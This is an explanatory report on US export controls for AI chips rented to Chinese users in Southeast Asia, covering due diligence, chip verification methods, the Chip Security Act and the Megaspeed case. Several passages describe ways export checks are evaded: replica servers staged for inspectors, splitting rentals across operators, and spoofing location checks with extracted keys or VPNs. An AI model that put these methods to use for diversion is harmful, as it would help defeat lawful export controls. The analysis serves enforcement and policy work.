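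The rule is based on ownership, not other forms of control, and it applies to companies that listed parties own but not to listed parties' parent companies. A stake below the rule's threshold is still a warning sign. An exporter that knows a listed party owns part of its customer must determine the percentage, and if it can't, it needs a license before going ahead.

The Affiliates Rule is not currently in force. BIS suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025 as part of a trade deal with China (International Trade Insights, 2025), and BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension until 10 January 2027. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had signaled the extension in September, citing efforts to reach a broader deal, according to Kharon.

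The headquarters test and the Affiliates Rule cover different companies. Tamarind has a Chinese parent, so a supplier needs a license to send it advanced chips. The Affiliates Rule would not apply to it, because listed parties own only 30 percent of it. A Thai subsidiary of a listed Singapore company has no Chinese parent, but the Affiliates Rule would restrict it as soon as BIS brought the rule back. Until then, BIS has to list such companies by name to restrict them, as it did with the six companies related to Megaspeed in November.

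The Affiliates Rule would also affect more goods than the headquarters test, which concerns advanced chips and related items. An Entity List restriction can cover everything subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), including ordinary network cables.

### What counts as knowing

A supplier needs a license under section 744.24 only if it has "knowledge" of what the data center will do. The EAR define that word broadly, and BIS's general guidance for exporters explains what they have to do about suspicious facts. Together they work roughly as follows:

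1. **Actual knowledge.** The operator tells Supermicro that it is buying 128 servers to rent to the Hangzhou company. Supermicro knows, and needs a license.
2. **High probability.** Nobody tells Supermicro, but the delivery papers list the Hangzhou company's engineers as the people who will test the servers. A supplier that is aware of a high probability has knowledge in the legal sense, even if it is not certain.
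3. **Red flags.** The operator refuses to identify its main customer. This does not prove anything, but the supplier now has a duty to inquire.
4. **Resolution.** If the operator then shows a contract with a Japanese carmaker and the contract checks out, the supplier can go ahead. If it gives no good explanation, the supplier must stop, or take the matter to BIS.

The regulations give no percentage for "high probability", but they allow officials to infer awareness when someone consciously disregards known facts or deliberately avoids learning them. Telling staff not to ask about customers therefore does not protect a sales manager.

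The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has traditionally let exporters rely on what their customers tell them unless there are red flags. It moved away from this in the November rule, whose summary requires "robust due diligence" on customers as part of complying with the new control. A supplier that asks no questions and sees no red flags may lack the knowledge that would trigger the license requirement, yet it has not done the checks that BIS calls for. BIS could argue that a supplier that skipped a required check was avoiding the answer.

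BIS can also give companies knowledge by publishing facts. In May 2025 it told industry that certain Chinese chips, including some of Huawei's Ascend line, had probably been made in violation of American rules. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* described this as giving industry the agency's own knowledge. A newspaper report can have a similar effect, since a supplier that sends servers to Speedmatrix after the Times article can hardly treat that company as an ordinary customer.

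Ignorance is a weaker defense when the chips go to a Chinese-owned company itself. The headquarters test for these chips is now in a part of the EAR whose license requirements generally apply regardless of what the supplier knows. If Tamarind deceived a supplier about its parent company, the supplier could still have broken the law by delivering the servers. Careful checks would still help the supplier, because BIS considers them when it sets penalties.

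The penalties for getting this wrong may rise. A bill in Congress would increase the maximum civil penalty to four times the value of a transaction, or $1.2 million if that is more, according to Morgan Lewis' *Global Data Center Projects Face Expanding US National Security Scrutiny* (2026). For $40 million of servers, the maximum would be $160 million, twice what it is now. Other proposals would give BIS ten years instead of five to bring a case, and would pay rewards to whistleblowers. The rewards could matter a great deal, because a reseller's employees often know who its real customer is when none of its documents show it.

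### Which warning signs are useful

BIS listed 11 red flags for advanced chips in BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). Several are signs of smuggling, such as a delivery to a home address or to a data center without enough power to run the machines. These are the most relevant to a rental:

- The supplier cannot find out where the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, or the customer refuses to disclose it.
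- A company that rents out computing power cannot affirm that its users are not headquartered in China.
- The customer never received advanced chips before October 2022, when the controls began.
- The customer has almost no presence online, or its English website differs suspiciously from the version in another language.

Some red flags are much stronger evidence than others. Nearly all AI cloud start-ups are new, so having received no chips before October 2022 is weak evidence that a customer is hiding something. In an invented example, 50 of 1,000 new customers secretly work for Chinese companies. If 45 of those 50 and 570 of the 950 honest customers received no chips before October 2022, only 7 percent of the customers with this red flag are hiding something. If 25 of the 50 and 19 of the 950 refuse to name their parent company, 57 percent of those who refuse are hiding something. Both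 red flags call for an inquiry, but only the refusal comes close to showing a high probability of concealment on its own.

When BIS published the list, renting to Chinese companies was generally lawful, so a Chinese user mattered only as a warning sign that the chips might be used on AI models for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. A supplier could resolve that concern by finding out that the user was, say, an online shop. Since 19 November, the supplier has needed a license if that shop uses more than 12 million TPP for anything except recommendations, even when the work is harmless.

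Under the guidance, suppliers should also look more closely at data centers that can run more than 10 megawatts of advanced servers. At 10 kilowatts per server, that is 1,000 H100 servers with a combined TPP of about 127 million. The November threshold is less than a tenth of that, and a cluster of 95 H100 servers exceeds it while drawing less than 1 megawatt. A supplier that still uses the 10-megawatt figure from 2025 to decide which data centers to examine closely will therefore miss most of the rentals that now need a license.

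BIS recommends that suppliers ask for written statements about the end user, the purpose, and the headquarters of everyone involved. A company that rents out computing power should also attest that it is not giving access to train models on behalf of Chinese companies. A dishonest company can easily sign such statements, but they make it hard for an operator to claim later that it misunderstood the question. Refusing to sign can also be a red flag.

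Operators in Southeast Asia have reason to take the guidance seriously, even though many have never dealt with BIS. A&O Shearman's *AI Diffusion Rule Rescinded* noted that the guidance named cloud providers outside the United States, whereas earlier rules and guidance had mentioned only American ones. BIS also warned that it could put a foreign company on the Entity List for training dangerous models for Chinese parties, even if the company had broken no rule. A listing could be worse than a fine for an operator that needs new chips every few years.

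### What seller, landlord and operator can find out

In January 2025, BIS acknowledged that one company may own a data center while others guard it, own its chips, control the passwords and use the computing power. Each company sees a different part of the arrangement.

A chip seller has the most influence over an operator before delivery, because the operator still wants the chips. The seller can ask for a business plan, the source of the money and the name of the largest customer, and it can refuse to ship if the answers make no sense. Once the servers are running, the seller has little influence and few ways to learn about new tenants. Nvidia usually sells to a server maker, so it depends on someone else to ask these questions.

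The landlord knows who rents the hall and who visits it. It can notice that the operator has three employees and that all the engineers come from one Chinese company. But it has no contract with the operator's customers and normally no right to see a list of them. It is also unclear whether the landlord must get a license when the use of the chips changes. The Bureau of Industry and Security includes the data center's "owner" among the parties it makes responsible, and that could mean a landlord. But a company that only supplies a building and electricity transfers no chips, so the duty more naturally falls on the operator.

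The operator can learn the most, especially about a customer that deals with it directly. It sees who signs, who pays, where the logins come from and who calls for support. None of this is conclusive. A login from Singapore may come from an engineer in Hangzhou using a VPN, and a support call in Mandarin means little in Malaysia or Singapore, where millions of people speak it. Payment is better evidence. If a Singapore start-up with no revenue pays $5.5 million for a 90-day rental, the operator should ask where the money came from.

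### Identity checks for cloud customers

The U.S. government has tried to require American cloud companies to ask such questions. According to the law firm Benesch, an executive order of January 2021 required the Commerce Department to propose rules for verifying foreign customers' identities, mainly because foreign hackers were renting American servers. A 2023 order added a requirement to report foreign customers who train AI models that could help with cyberattacks. Commerce proposed rules for both in January 2024. The rules would also have required American providers to make sure their foreign resellers checked customers.

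Fenwick's *Latest Updates in Trade Controls for the Tech Sector* reported that American providers were preparing stricter customer checks in anticipation. But Commerce had not issued a final rule when President Trump took office in January 2025, and on his first day he revoked the 2023 order, which was the basis for the training reports. The 2021 order, which he had signed at the end of his first term, still supported the identity checks.

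Even a final rule would have missed much of the trade in Southeast Asia, because it would not have covered a Malaysian operator unconnected to an American provider. BIS has since used export licenses to impose customer checks, as in its January 2026 rule on sales to China. It can do the same for Malaysian operators now that they need licenses for new chips, but those checks would not cover chips that arrived earlier without a license.

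Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed a broader scheme in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023). Providers would identify customers who buy very large amounts of computing power, keep records on them and report the most worrying cases to the government. Small customers would be exempt. The scheme would be more precise than restricting chips for a whole country, since most customers in Malaysia have nothing to do with China.

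A customer can stay under any such threshold by splitting its order. The Hangzhou company could rent about 340 H100s from each of three operators under three names, and each operator would see a customer with only 5.4 million TPP. The operators could discover this only by comparing their customer lists, which they treat as trade secrets. A government could collect and compare the lists, but it would need to establish that the three companies had the same beneficial user.

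### What bank rules achieve and miss

Banks have dealt with this problem for decades. Under the U.S. Treasury's Customer Due Diligence Rule, a bank that opens an account for a company must generally identify every person who owns 25 percent or more of it, and one person with significant control over it. In November 2026 the Treasury proposed changes to the rule, including to how often banks must collect this information, according to WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026).

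The rule gives investigators a real person to look for and makes anonymous accounts harder to open. But it would work badly in Tamarind's case. If five people in Hangzhou each owned a fifth of the Cayman holding company, each would own 11 percent of Tamarind, well below the 25 percent threshold. The listed company's 30 percent stake would not identify anyone either, unless one person owned at least five-sixths of that company. The bank would have met its minimum duty by recording the chief executive in Kuala Lumpur, so its form would name nobody in China.

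A form is also reliable only if someone checks it properly. Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested such checks in *Global Shell Games* (2012) by posing as customers who wanted to stay anonymous and writing to more than 3,700 firms in 182 countries that set up companies for clients. International standards called for identity checks, but in nearly half of the replies the firms did not ask for proper identification, and in 22 percent they asked for no identity documents at all. Firms in well-known tax havens were stricter than those in rich countries such as the United States, which suggests that enforcement matters more than a country's reputation.

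For computing power, the larger problem is that a reseller's beneficial owner may not be the beneficial user of its chips. A Singapore reseller with honest Singaporean owners can give the bank all their names, pass ownership checks and still rent all its chips to the Hangzhou company.

The operator sees only that the reseller in Singapore pays on time, but the reseller's bank also sees where the money comes from. If $1.8 million comes in from Hangzhou on the first of every month and $1.7 million goes out to Johor on the third, the bank has a good idea of who is paying for the chips.

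## What inspectors can verify about chips and their use

A bank sees the payments but not the chips. An official who visits the data center in Johor sees the chips, but they look the same whoever is paying for them. To enforce its rules, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) may need answers to four separate questions:

- **Location:** Are the chips where the operator declared them to be?
- **Holder:** Which company has them in its possession?
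- **User:** Whose programs run on them?
- **Use:** What do those programs do?

To catch smuggling, BIS needs to know little more than where a chip is. For a rental, it has to know who is using the chip, and sometimes what for, because the November rule exempts recommendation systems. Officials and researchers developed most of the available methods to catch smugglers, so the methods are much better at establishing a chip's location than anything else.

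| Method | What it can establish | Main cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit by officials | Location and holder, on one day | Scarce officers, travel | Staged sites, replica servers |
| Sampling of serial numbers | Location of a whole stock, with a known probability | An up-to-date inventory | Swapped labels |
| Request to send in a chip | Location and holder | Secure storage, trained staff | Swapped labels, chips flown back in time |
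| Signal delay | Rough location of a running chip | Software and a network of servers | Stolen keys, silent chips |
| Power records | Whether machines are running | Little | No link to any customer |
| Billing and allocation records | User and amount of computing power | Access to confidential records | False records, resellers |
| Workload patterns | Sometimes the use | Monitoring equipment, expert analysis | Similar patterns, deliberate disguise |

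### Visits by officials

An end-use check can take place before BIS grants a license or after the goods arrive. In the year to September 2025, BIS completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. All but 54 came after shipment. The checks covered every kind of product BIS controls, not just chips.

Export control officers stationed at American embassies and consulates made about 88 percent of the checks, or roughly 1,620. Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025) reported that BIS had 12 of these officers in June 2025 and wanted 30. Twelve officers would each have averaged about 135 checks in the year, or two to three a week.

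According to BIS's *ECO* page for Singapore, the regional office there covers eight countries, including Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand, Australia and New Zealand. One officer would need 110 working days, about half a year's work, to spend two days at each of the 55 data centers operating in Malaysia.

The head of BIS told Congress that the agency had 25 enforcement officials overseas and was asking for money to station 65 (Kessler 2026, *FY27 BIS Budget*). That count may include jobs other than export control officer. The request would raise the enforcement unit's budget from $122 million to $301 million. The unit's chief said it had received $87 million in fiscal year 2025 and called its resources "spread thin" (Peters 2026, *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*).

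More visits will help only if inspectors can tell real servers from fake ones. In March 2026, federal prosecutors charged three men affiliated with Supermicro with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of servers to China through companies in Southeast Asia. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), the group allegedly deceived inspectors by setting out non-working replica servers, with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, in place of machines it had already shipped to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm.

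Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check the credentials of the people they meet against a list submitted in advance, test whether the equipment works and examine the labels for tampering. They also discuss inspections by live video, which are cheaper. Software can now generate convincing fake video, so the inspector would give unpredictable instructions, such as asking staff to open a particular rack or hold up a code.

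Even an honest inspection covers only the site the inspector visits. In the 1980s the International Atomic Energy Agency mainly inspected nuclear facilities that countries had declared, and it missed Iraq's secret weapons program. An operator could likewise show BIS a full data hall in Johor while chips it never declared run elsewhere.

### Serial numbers and samples

An inspector doesn't have to check every machine. Suppose the operator in Johor has 128 servers on its books and has secretly sold some of them. The inspector picks servers at random from the inventory and asks to see each one. With *N* servers, *m* of them missing and *n* in the sample, the probability of finding at least one gap is

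P = 1 − C(N − m, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the chance that every server in the sample happens to be present.

| Servers missing out of 128 | Chance with a sample of 10 | Chance with a sample of 20 | Chance with a sample of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 16% | 31% |
| 6 | 39% | 65% | 90% |
| 13 | 67% | 90% | 99% |

Checking a sample of 20 servers will therefore probably expose an operator that has sold a tenth of its stock, but probably not one that has sold a single machine. The size of the site makes little difference. If 5 percent of the servers are missing, 59 random checks give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing server, whether the site should have 10,000 or 100,000.

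These probabilities assume that the inspector recognizes a fake. If a replica passes inspection nine times out of ten, the chance of catching the operator with 13 missing servers falls from 90 percent to about 19 percent. Switching on a few servers helps more than adding servers to the sample, because a running advanced AI chip can prove its identity with a secret cryptographic key, and an empty box with a sticker can't.

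The inspector also needs to know which chips belong at the site. BIS has license applications and export filings, but Avellar and Grunewald point out that these record shipments over time rather than current stock. The general record-keeping rules do not require inventory logs. If an operator has legitimately moved servers or replaced failed chips, the old paperwork will not match the chips on site, even though no crime occurred.

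BIS could instead choose serial numbers at random and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to an American embassy or consulate for inspection. Avellar and Grunewald expect this to cause data centers little disruption, because operators already replace failed chips. At an American supercomputing center with 1,056 chips, staff replaced about 0.45 percent a year.

A smuggler might pass a mail-in check by flying a single chip from Shenzhen to Kuala Lumpur within the 48-hour deadline. A shorter deadline and an established courier, whose records show where the parcel was sent from, would make that harder. Avellar and Grunewald rate mail-in checks highly, but based on judgment rather than tests. *Tracking AI Chips*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, favors signal delay and physical inspections over mail-in checks.

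### From signal delay to distance

To measure delay, a server at a known location, called a landmark, sends a random number to the chip, which signs it with its secret key and sends it back. The signature identifies the chip, and the round-trip time sets a maximum distance between the chip and the landmark.

Light travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond in glass fiber. The signal has to go out and come back, so each millisecond of delay corresponds to at most 100 kilometers of distance. If a landmark server in Singapore gets an answer over fiber in 2 milliseconds, the chip is at most 200 kilometers away. Radio signals travel through air about one and a half times as fast, so a cautious inspector would allow for 300 kilometers.

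Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is almost 2,000 kilometers from Singapore. A chip there would take about 20 milliseconds to respond over fiber, and about 13 even if the signal traveled at the speed of light in air. A response in 2 milliseconds therefore rules out Hainan and the mainland beyond it. A computer in Johor could impersonate the chip only if it had the key. Otherwise, it would have to forward the random number to China and wait for the signature.

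Indirect cable routes, busy network equipment and the time the chip needs to compute its signature all lengthen the delay, so a chip that hasn't been tampered with can seem farther away than it is, but not nearer. If an answer takes 40 milliseconds, the chip could be anywhere within 4,000 kilometers of the landmark. It could be in a data center in northern Thailand with a roundabout connection or in one in Shenzhen with a direct private line. To tell these cases apart, the network needs a landmark close to the Thai site.

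Answers from several landmarks narrow the area. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes ways to combine them, including one that uses past measurements to find the most probable location. The result is still rough. A circle of 200 kilometers around Singapore includes Johor and the Indonesian island of Batam, so the answer above would not reveal a move between them, even though such a move now needs an American license. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early paper on the idea, argues that signal delay is much less precise than GPS but harder to fake, and precise enough for export controls.

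The method has several weaknesses:

- Someone who extracts the key from a chip in China can answer from a computer in Johor. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) notes that stronger physical protection of the key would make the results much more trustworthy.
- Someone who controls a landmark can falsify the measurements.
- A chip cannot answer while it is in a crate. American authorities have hidden tracking devices in some shipments that they considered risky, according to a Reuters report that Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) quotes.
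- A smuggled chip can simply stay silent, as can an honest chip that has broken down or that its owner has disconnected.

BIS needs a central register because it can notice a missing response only if it knows which chips should respond. Missing responses also create work. If 1 percent of 100,000 registered chips failed to respond in a given week, someone would have to account for 1,000 chips. CSET expects the system to generate leads for inspectors to follow up, so BIS could choose its visits better but would still need people to make them.

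Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chip software would cost less than $1 million to develop and that the landmarks would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run. The annual figure is 2 to 10 percent of BIS's current enforcement budget. CSET describes the cost as feasible but "non-trivial" and argues that the method's shortcomings have received too little attention.

### Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act

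Avellar and Grunewald report that Nvidia has confirmed it is developing software that estimates a chip's location from its communication delays with servers that Nvidia runs. The software will reportedly appear first on Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200. Installing it is optional, so smugglers have no reason to use it, though honest operators could do so to reassure their suppliers.

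The Chip Security Act would require some form of verification. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025 (CSIS, *The Architecture of AI Leadership*), and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026. The committee's version would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a security mechanism for exported chips. As far as practicable, the mechanism must make it possible to verify whether someone has illegally diverted a chip.

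Signal delay is only one way to comply. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that periodic audits at the approved site would also count, and that the Commerce Department decides which mechanism to require. Rehman disclaims any legal expertise but soundly objects that "periodic" audits need not be unannounced. People who expect a visit can prepare for it, as they allegedly did with replica servers in the Supermicro case.

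The act is now part of the annual defense bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Negotiators released the bill's text on 8 December 2026, and Bloomberg expected Congress to pass the chip controls within days, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026). The Swedish news site Techkoll reported in *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) that the text still had to go through the House Rules Committee and a final vote in both chambers.

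The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, later said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him that the company could meet them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays his account from MIT Technology Review. Nvidia put nothing in writing, so this is weak evidence by itself. A working prototype on the H100 and Nvidia's own software are better evidence that the basic measurement is possible, but they do not show that it would withstand a well-funded attacker.

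Critics also worry about security, because every added function gives hackers something to attack, and foreign customers may suspect a hidden off switch. Supporters can reply that a chip only needs to sign a random number, which gives the landmark no power to read a customer's data or stop the chip. That is true of the design, but the software that handles the messages could still contain a flaw.

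Operators may not want an American agency or chip maker to keep a map of their equipment. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests letting a chip measure its own distance from a landmark and prove only that it is in a permitted area. CSET recommends that an independent organization certified by BIS run the landmarks, to avoid conflicts of interest.

CSIS, a Washington think tank, asked whether such measures would preserve global trust in American technology. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, argues that verification would increase sales, because BIS could approve exports it would otherwise refuse for fear of smuggling. That is plausible for a buyer whose only problem is the risk of smuggling. Verification helps an operator in Johor much less, because BIS would still want to know who is renting the chips.

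### Why a chip's location does not identify its tenant

If all 1,024 H100s in Johor respond to the Singapore landmark within 2 milliseconds, every hour for 90 days, BIS has strong evidence that nobody took them to China. The responses would be the same whether the tenant was a Malaysian bank or the Hangzhou company, because each chip signs with its own key, without involving the tenant's program. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* makes the same point about a chip in Singapore, which could be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China.

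Measuring the delay to the tenant's computer would not solve the problem, because the Hangzhou engineers could work through a rented computer in Singapore, and the measurement would locate only that computer.

### Power, network and billing records

The operator's records come closer to identifying the user. Allocation logs show which machines the operator assigned to each customer and when, and invoices show what each customer paid for. Avellar and Grunewald propose that cloud companies compile such records on large customers and report twice a year to BIS or an accredited auditor, though no such accreditation exists yet.

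Suppose the operator in Johor reports that it provides the Hangzhou company with 94 servers (752 chips), just below the November threshold. At $2.50 per chip-hour, the bill for 90 days should be about $4.1 million. If the company paid $5.5 million, either the price was higher or the company had more chips than the operator reported. The auditor can check the price in the contract and the number of chips in the allocation log.

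Inspectors can also check electricity use. A hall with 128 busy H100 servers should draw about 1.3 megawatts before cooling. If the meter shows 0.4 megawatts, at most 40 servers can be running at full load, and the rest are idle, missing or fake. This check can expose replicas even if their serial numbers are perfect, because replicas draw no power. But meter readings don't show which customer is using the machines.

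Network records show how much data moves and between which addresses. They can contradict an operator's account, for instance if a customer that supposedly serves the Malaysian public has hardly any traffic with Malaysia. They are less useful for identifying the customer, which can disguise its location.

The operator produces most of these records and can falsify them, but it is much harder to make false logs agree with invoices, bank statements and an electricity bill from another company. Even an honest operator's records cover only its direct customers, so the auditor also needs the records of any reseller.

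Avellar and Grunewald propose adding up the computation each customer uses over time. An auditor checking compliance with the November rule would instead look for the largest number of chips available to Chinese customers at any one time.

### What an operator can infer about the work

An operator that cannot read a tenant's work still knows how many chips the job uses and how long it runs, which limits the job's size. The total computation is roughly

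total operations = peak speed per chip × utilization × seconds × number of chips

Utilization is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a program reaches. At 40 percent utilization, which is ordinary for training, 1,024 H100s running for 90 days perform about 3.2 × 10²⁴ operations at 16 bits. The operator can therefore rule out a training run many times larger on these chips, no matter what the tenant has encrypted.

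Communication between the servers is another clue. In ordinary training, each group of chips works on its own batch of text and then exchanges corrections with the others, so that all keep the same version of the model. For a model with 70 billion parameters, one set of corrections at 16 bits each comes to 140 gigabytes, and the exchange may repeat every few seconds for weeks. Power use across the cluster often rises and falls in time with these exchanges.

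Demand on a service that answers users' questions rises and falls daily. Such a service also usually has little traffic between servers, because a single server can hold the 70-billion-parameter model and answer on its own, and a 500-token reply is only about two kilobytes of text.

Several common kinds of work blur this picture:

- In reinforcement learning, a model generates many attempts at a task and then learns from the best ones. Much of the computing goes into generating the attempts, so a training run can look like a service answering questions.
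- A company that uses a model to write millions of training examples keeps its chips fully busy day and night, though it is not training anything at that moment.
- The largest models need several servers to answer one question, which produces heavy traffic between machines.
- Some training methods exchange corrections only occasionally, to cope with slow connections between sites.

A tenant that wants to mislead the operator can also add false traffic or vary its workload on purpose.

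Research gives little reason to think that an operator could detect such a disguise. In *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (2022), Tang and colleagues released labeled records of processor and memory use from a university cluster so that others could build programs to recognize which kind of neural network a job was training, but the cluster's users had no reason to hide what they were doing. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) listed verifying how customers use computing power as an unsolved problem. In 2026, Avellar and Grunewald looked for methods that could be ready within about a year and did not include automatic recognition of workloads. For checking use, they proposed only the audits of billing and usage records and comparing the customer's stated purpose with its known business.

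Inspectors can compare a customer's stated purpose with its business with little effort. A biology laboratory that rents thousands of chips would attract attention, but a front company can easily avoid this by choosing a line of business that explains its demand.

The November rule covers both training a model and running one, so for most rentals, whether the supplier needs a license does not depend on telling training from other uses. It can depend on whether the chips are used for a recommendation system, but usage patterns are even less help in determining that. As with other AI models, training a large recommendation system involves regular exchanges between many chips, and running one follows the hours when people are awake. An auditor would do better to check whether the customer has an online shop or video app large enough to need the chips it rents.

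Counting chips also does not protect against small but dangerous jobs. Avellar and Grunewald warn that some of the most worrying uses, such as work on weapons of mass destruction, may not need exceptionally large amounts of computing power.

Encryption, contracts and confidential computing can all keep the operator from reading the programs or data themselves. But confidential computing might one day help inspectors if a chip could sign a statement about the program it was running without revealing the data. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* treats this as a research question and warns that such a tool could also be used for unnecessarily broad surveillance.

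### Vetted sites

BIS already has a model for combining several of these checks. In September 2024 it created the Data Center Validated End User program, which lets operators seek advance approval for particular sites. Suppliers can then send chips to an approved site without a separate license each time. In return, the operator gives BIS information about its security and customers and accepts on-site reviews. Avellar and Grunewald note that approved operators must also keep inventory logs and report twice a year.

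The program gives inspectors a list of chips, which ordinary export records lack. Operators have a reason to keep the list accurate because losing approval would slow their deliveries. BIS could offer a similar arrangement to operators in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand now that they need licenses for new chips. However, small operators may struggle to afford the security and paperwork, which would favor large companies.

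A half-yearly report can also miss short rentals. If the Hangzhou company rented 1,024 chips in January and stopped by April, a report listing only the customers at the end of June would omit it. An auditor would find the rental only by reading the allocation logs for the whole period.

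## The Megaspeed case

American officials had an unusually good chance to find out what Megaspeed International, a rental company in Singapore, did with its chips. They opened an inquiry in 2024, asked Nvidia for sales records, visited the company and questioned its chief executive. But when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put Megaspeed on the Entity List in November 2026, it cited only a risk of diversion.

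### A spin-off that bought billions of dollars of chips

Megaspeed began as the Singapore unit of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud computing company with state investors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Singapore company alleged to have helped China*. 7Road spun it off in 2023, about five months after the first American controls on AI chips. The Thai news site Thairath Online reported that the buyer was a British Virgin Islands company controlled by Megaspeed's founder, Huang Le, also known as Alice Huang. Megaspeed won Nvidia's official approval within four days of its creation and became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia, according to a Bloomberg report in Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026).

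Press reports put the size of Megaspeed's business at $2 billion, $4.6 billion or $13.3 billion because they count different things. The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* reported in October 2025 that the company's new Malaysian subsidiary had quickly bought nearly $2 billion of Nvidia's most advanced products. Thairath Online, citing Malaysian and Indonesian customs data, reported at least $4.6 billion of imports up to November 2025. The $4.6 billion bought about 136,000 chips, more than half of them from the Blackwell generation, at an average of $34,000 each.

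The $13.3 billion comes from internal records for 2024 and 2025 that Reuters reviewed. AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026) describes the sum as contracts for Nvidia hardware, but The Straits Times' *Megaspeed's US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) explains that it covers contracts, deposits, loans and linked transactions. Such a total can count the same money twice. If a customer paid Megaspeed a $1 billion deposit and Megaspeed spent it on servers, the records would contain $2 billion of transactions but only $1 billion of hardware. The actual records also include about $300 million of agreements between Megaspeed subsidiaries.

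The customs data are therefore the better guide to how much hardware arrived, although they would count a chip twice if Megaspeed moved it from Indonesia to Malaysia.

### What the investigators did

The Commerce Department opened its inquiry after noticing suspicious activity while monitoring for chip diversion, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026), issued on 17 November. In May 2025, Commerce investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed.

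They needed the indirect sales because Nvidia usually sells to server makers. The New York Times reported that most of the chips in Megaspeed's first $2 billion of purchases came from the American branch of a Chinese company. A letter published by Senator Cotton's office identifies the supplier as a subsidiary of Inspur, the blacklisted server maker. Such sales records can help investigators work out how many chips Megaspeed received, and perhaps their serial numbers, but not where the chips went afterwards.

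In June 2025, BIS agents and Singaporean law enforcement officers carried out an end-use check at Megaspeed and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the same month.

The departments did not disclose what the agents found. The presence of Singaporean officers suggests that the check took place in Singapore, where The New York Times found two employees in Megaspeed's office on a weekday. According to the customs data, the chips were in Malaysia and Indonesia, so a visit to the Singapore office would have let agents question managers and copy documents, but not count the chips.

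According to the letter from Senator Cotton's office, American officials found controlled chips still in boxes at a Malaysian data center. A smuggler might keep chips that way before sending them on, but so might an honest operator waiting for electricity or network equipment. Inspectors could tell the difference by recording the serial numbers and coming back a few months later.

After the June check, the Justice Department took the lead in a criminal investigation. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) found no report of charges against the company as of 24 November. The joint statement reports 17 people charged in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration, so prosecutors do bring such cases when they think they have the evidence, and they may still be gathering it against Megaspeed.

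### Smuggling, renting and ownership

The allegation that Megaspeed sent chips to China is separate from the allegation that Chinese customers used its chips in Southeast Asia, though news reports often present the case as a single smuggling scandal. The US government has also been investigating who owns the company, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026).

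| Claim | Illegal before 19 November 2026? | Evidence that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Megaspeed's chips went to China | Yes, without a license | Serial numbers of chips in China that match its purchases |
| Its chips in Southeast Asia served Alibaba | Generally not | Contracts, payments and logs of who used which machines |
| Megaspeed had its headquarters or ultimate parent in China | Yes, if suppliers sent it advanced chips without a license after 17 November 2023 | Where its managers worked and who controlled its owner |

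The main public evidence of smuggling is the gap between the number of chips Megaspeed imported and the number Nvidia saw in its data centers. Megaspeed imported more than 68,000 Blackwell chips, but Nvidia employees who visited saw only a few thousand, according to Crypto News Navigator's *Megaspeed's Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns*. That site collects other outlets' reporting, so the second number may be unreliable. If both numbers are right, most of the chips were elsewhere, possibly in China, but also possibly in boxes, at sites Nvidia did not visit, or with other buyers in the region.

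Nvidia said in October 2025 that it had made its own inquiry, talked to the US government and found no sign of diversion, according to a CNBC report on the news site Newsio. But Nvidia had billions of dollars of sales at stake, and its visits would have cleared Megaspeed only if its staff had matched the chips they saw to the full list of deliveries.

Electricity bills are an easy way to check how many chips are running. An H100's share of its server's power is 1.25 kilowatts, so 136,000 chips would draw about 170 megawatts before cooling, and Blackwell chips need more. Five thousand would draw about 6 megawatts. Meter readings from the halls that Megaspeed's companies rented would quickly show which figure was closer. A low reading would prove only that most of the chips were not running there. It would not show whether they were in storage or had been moved elsewhere.

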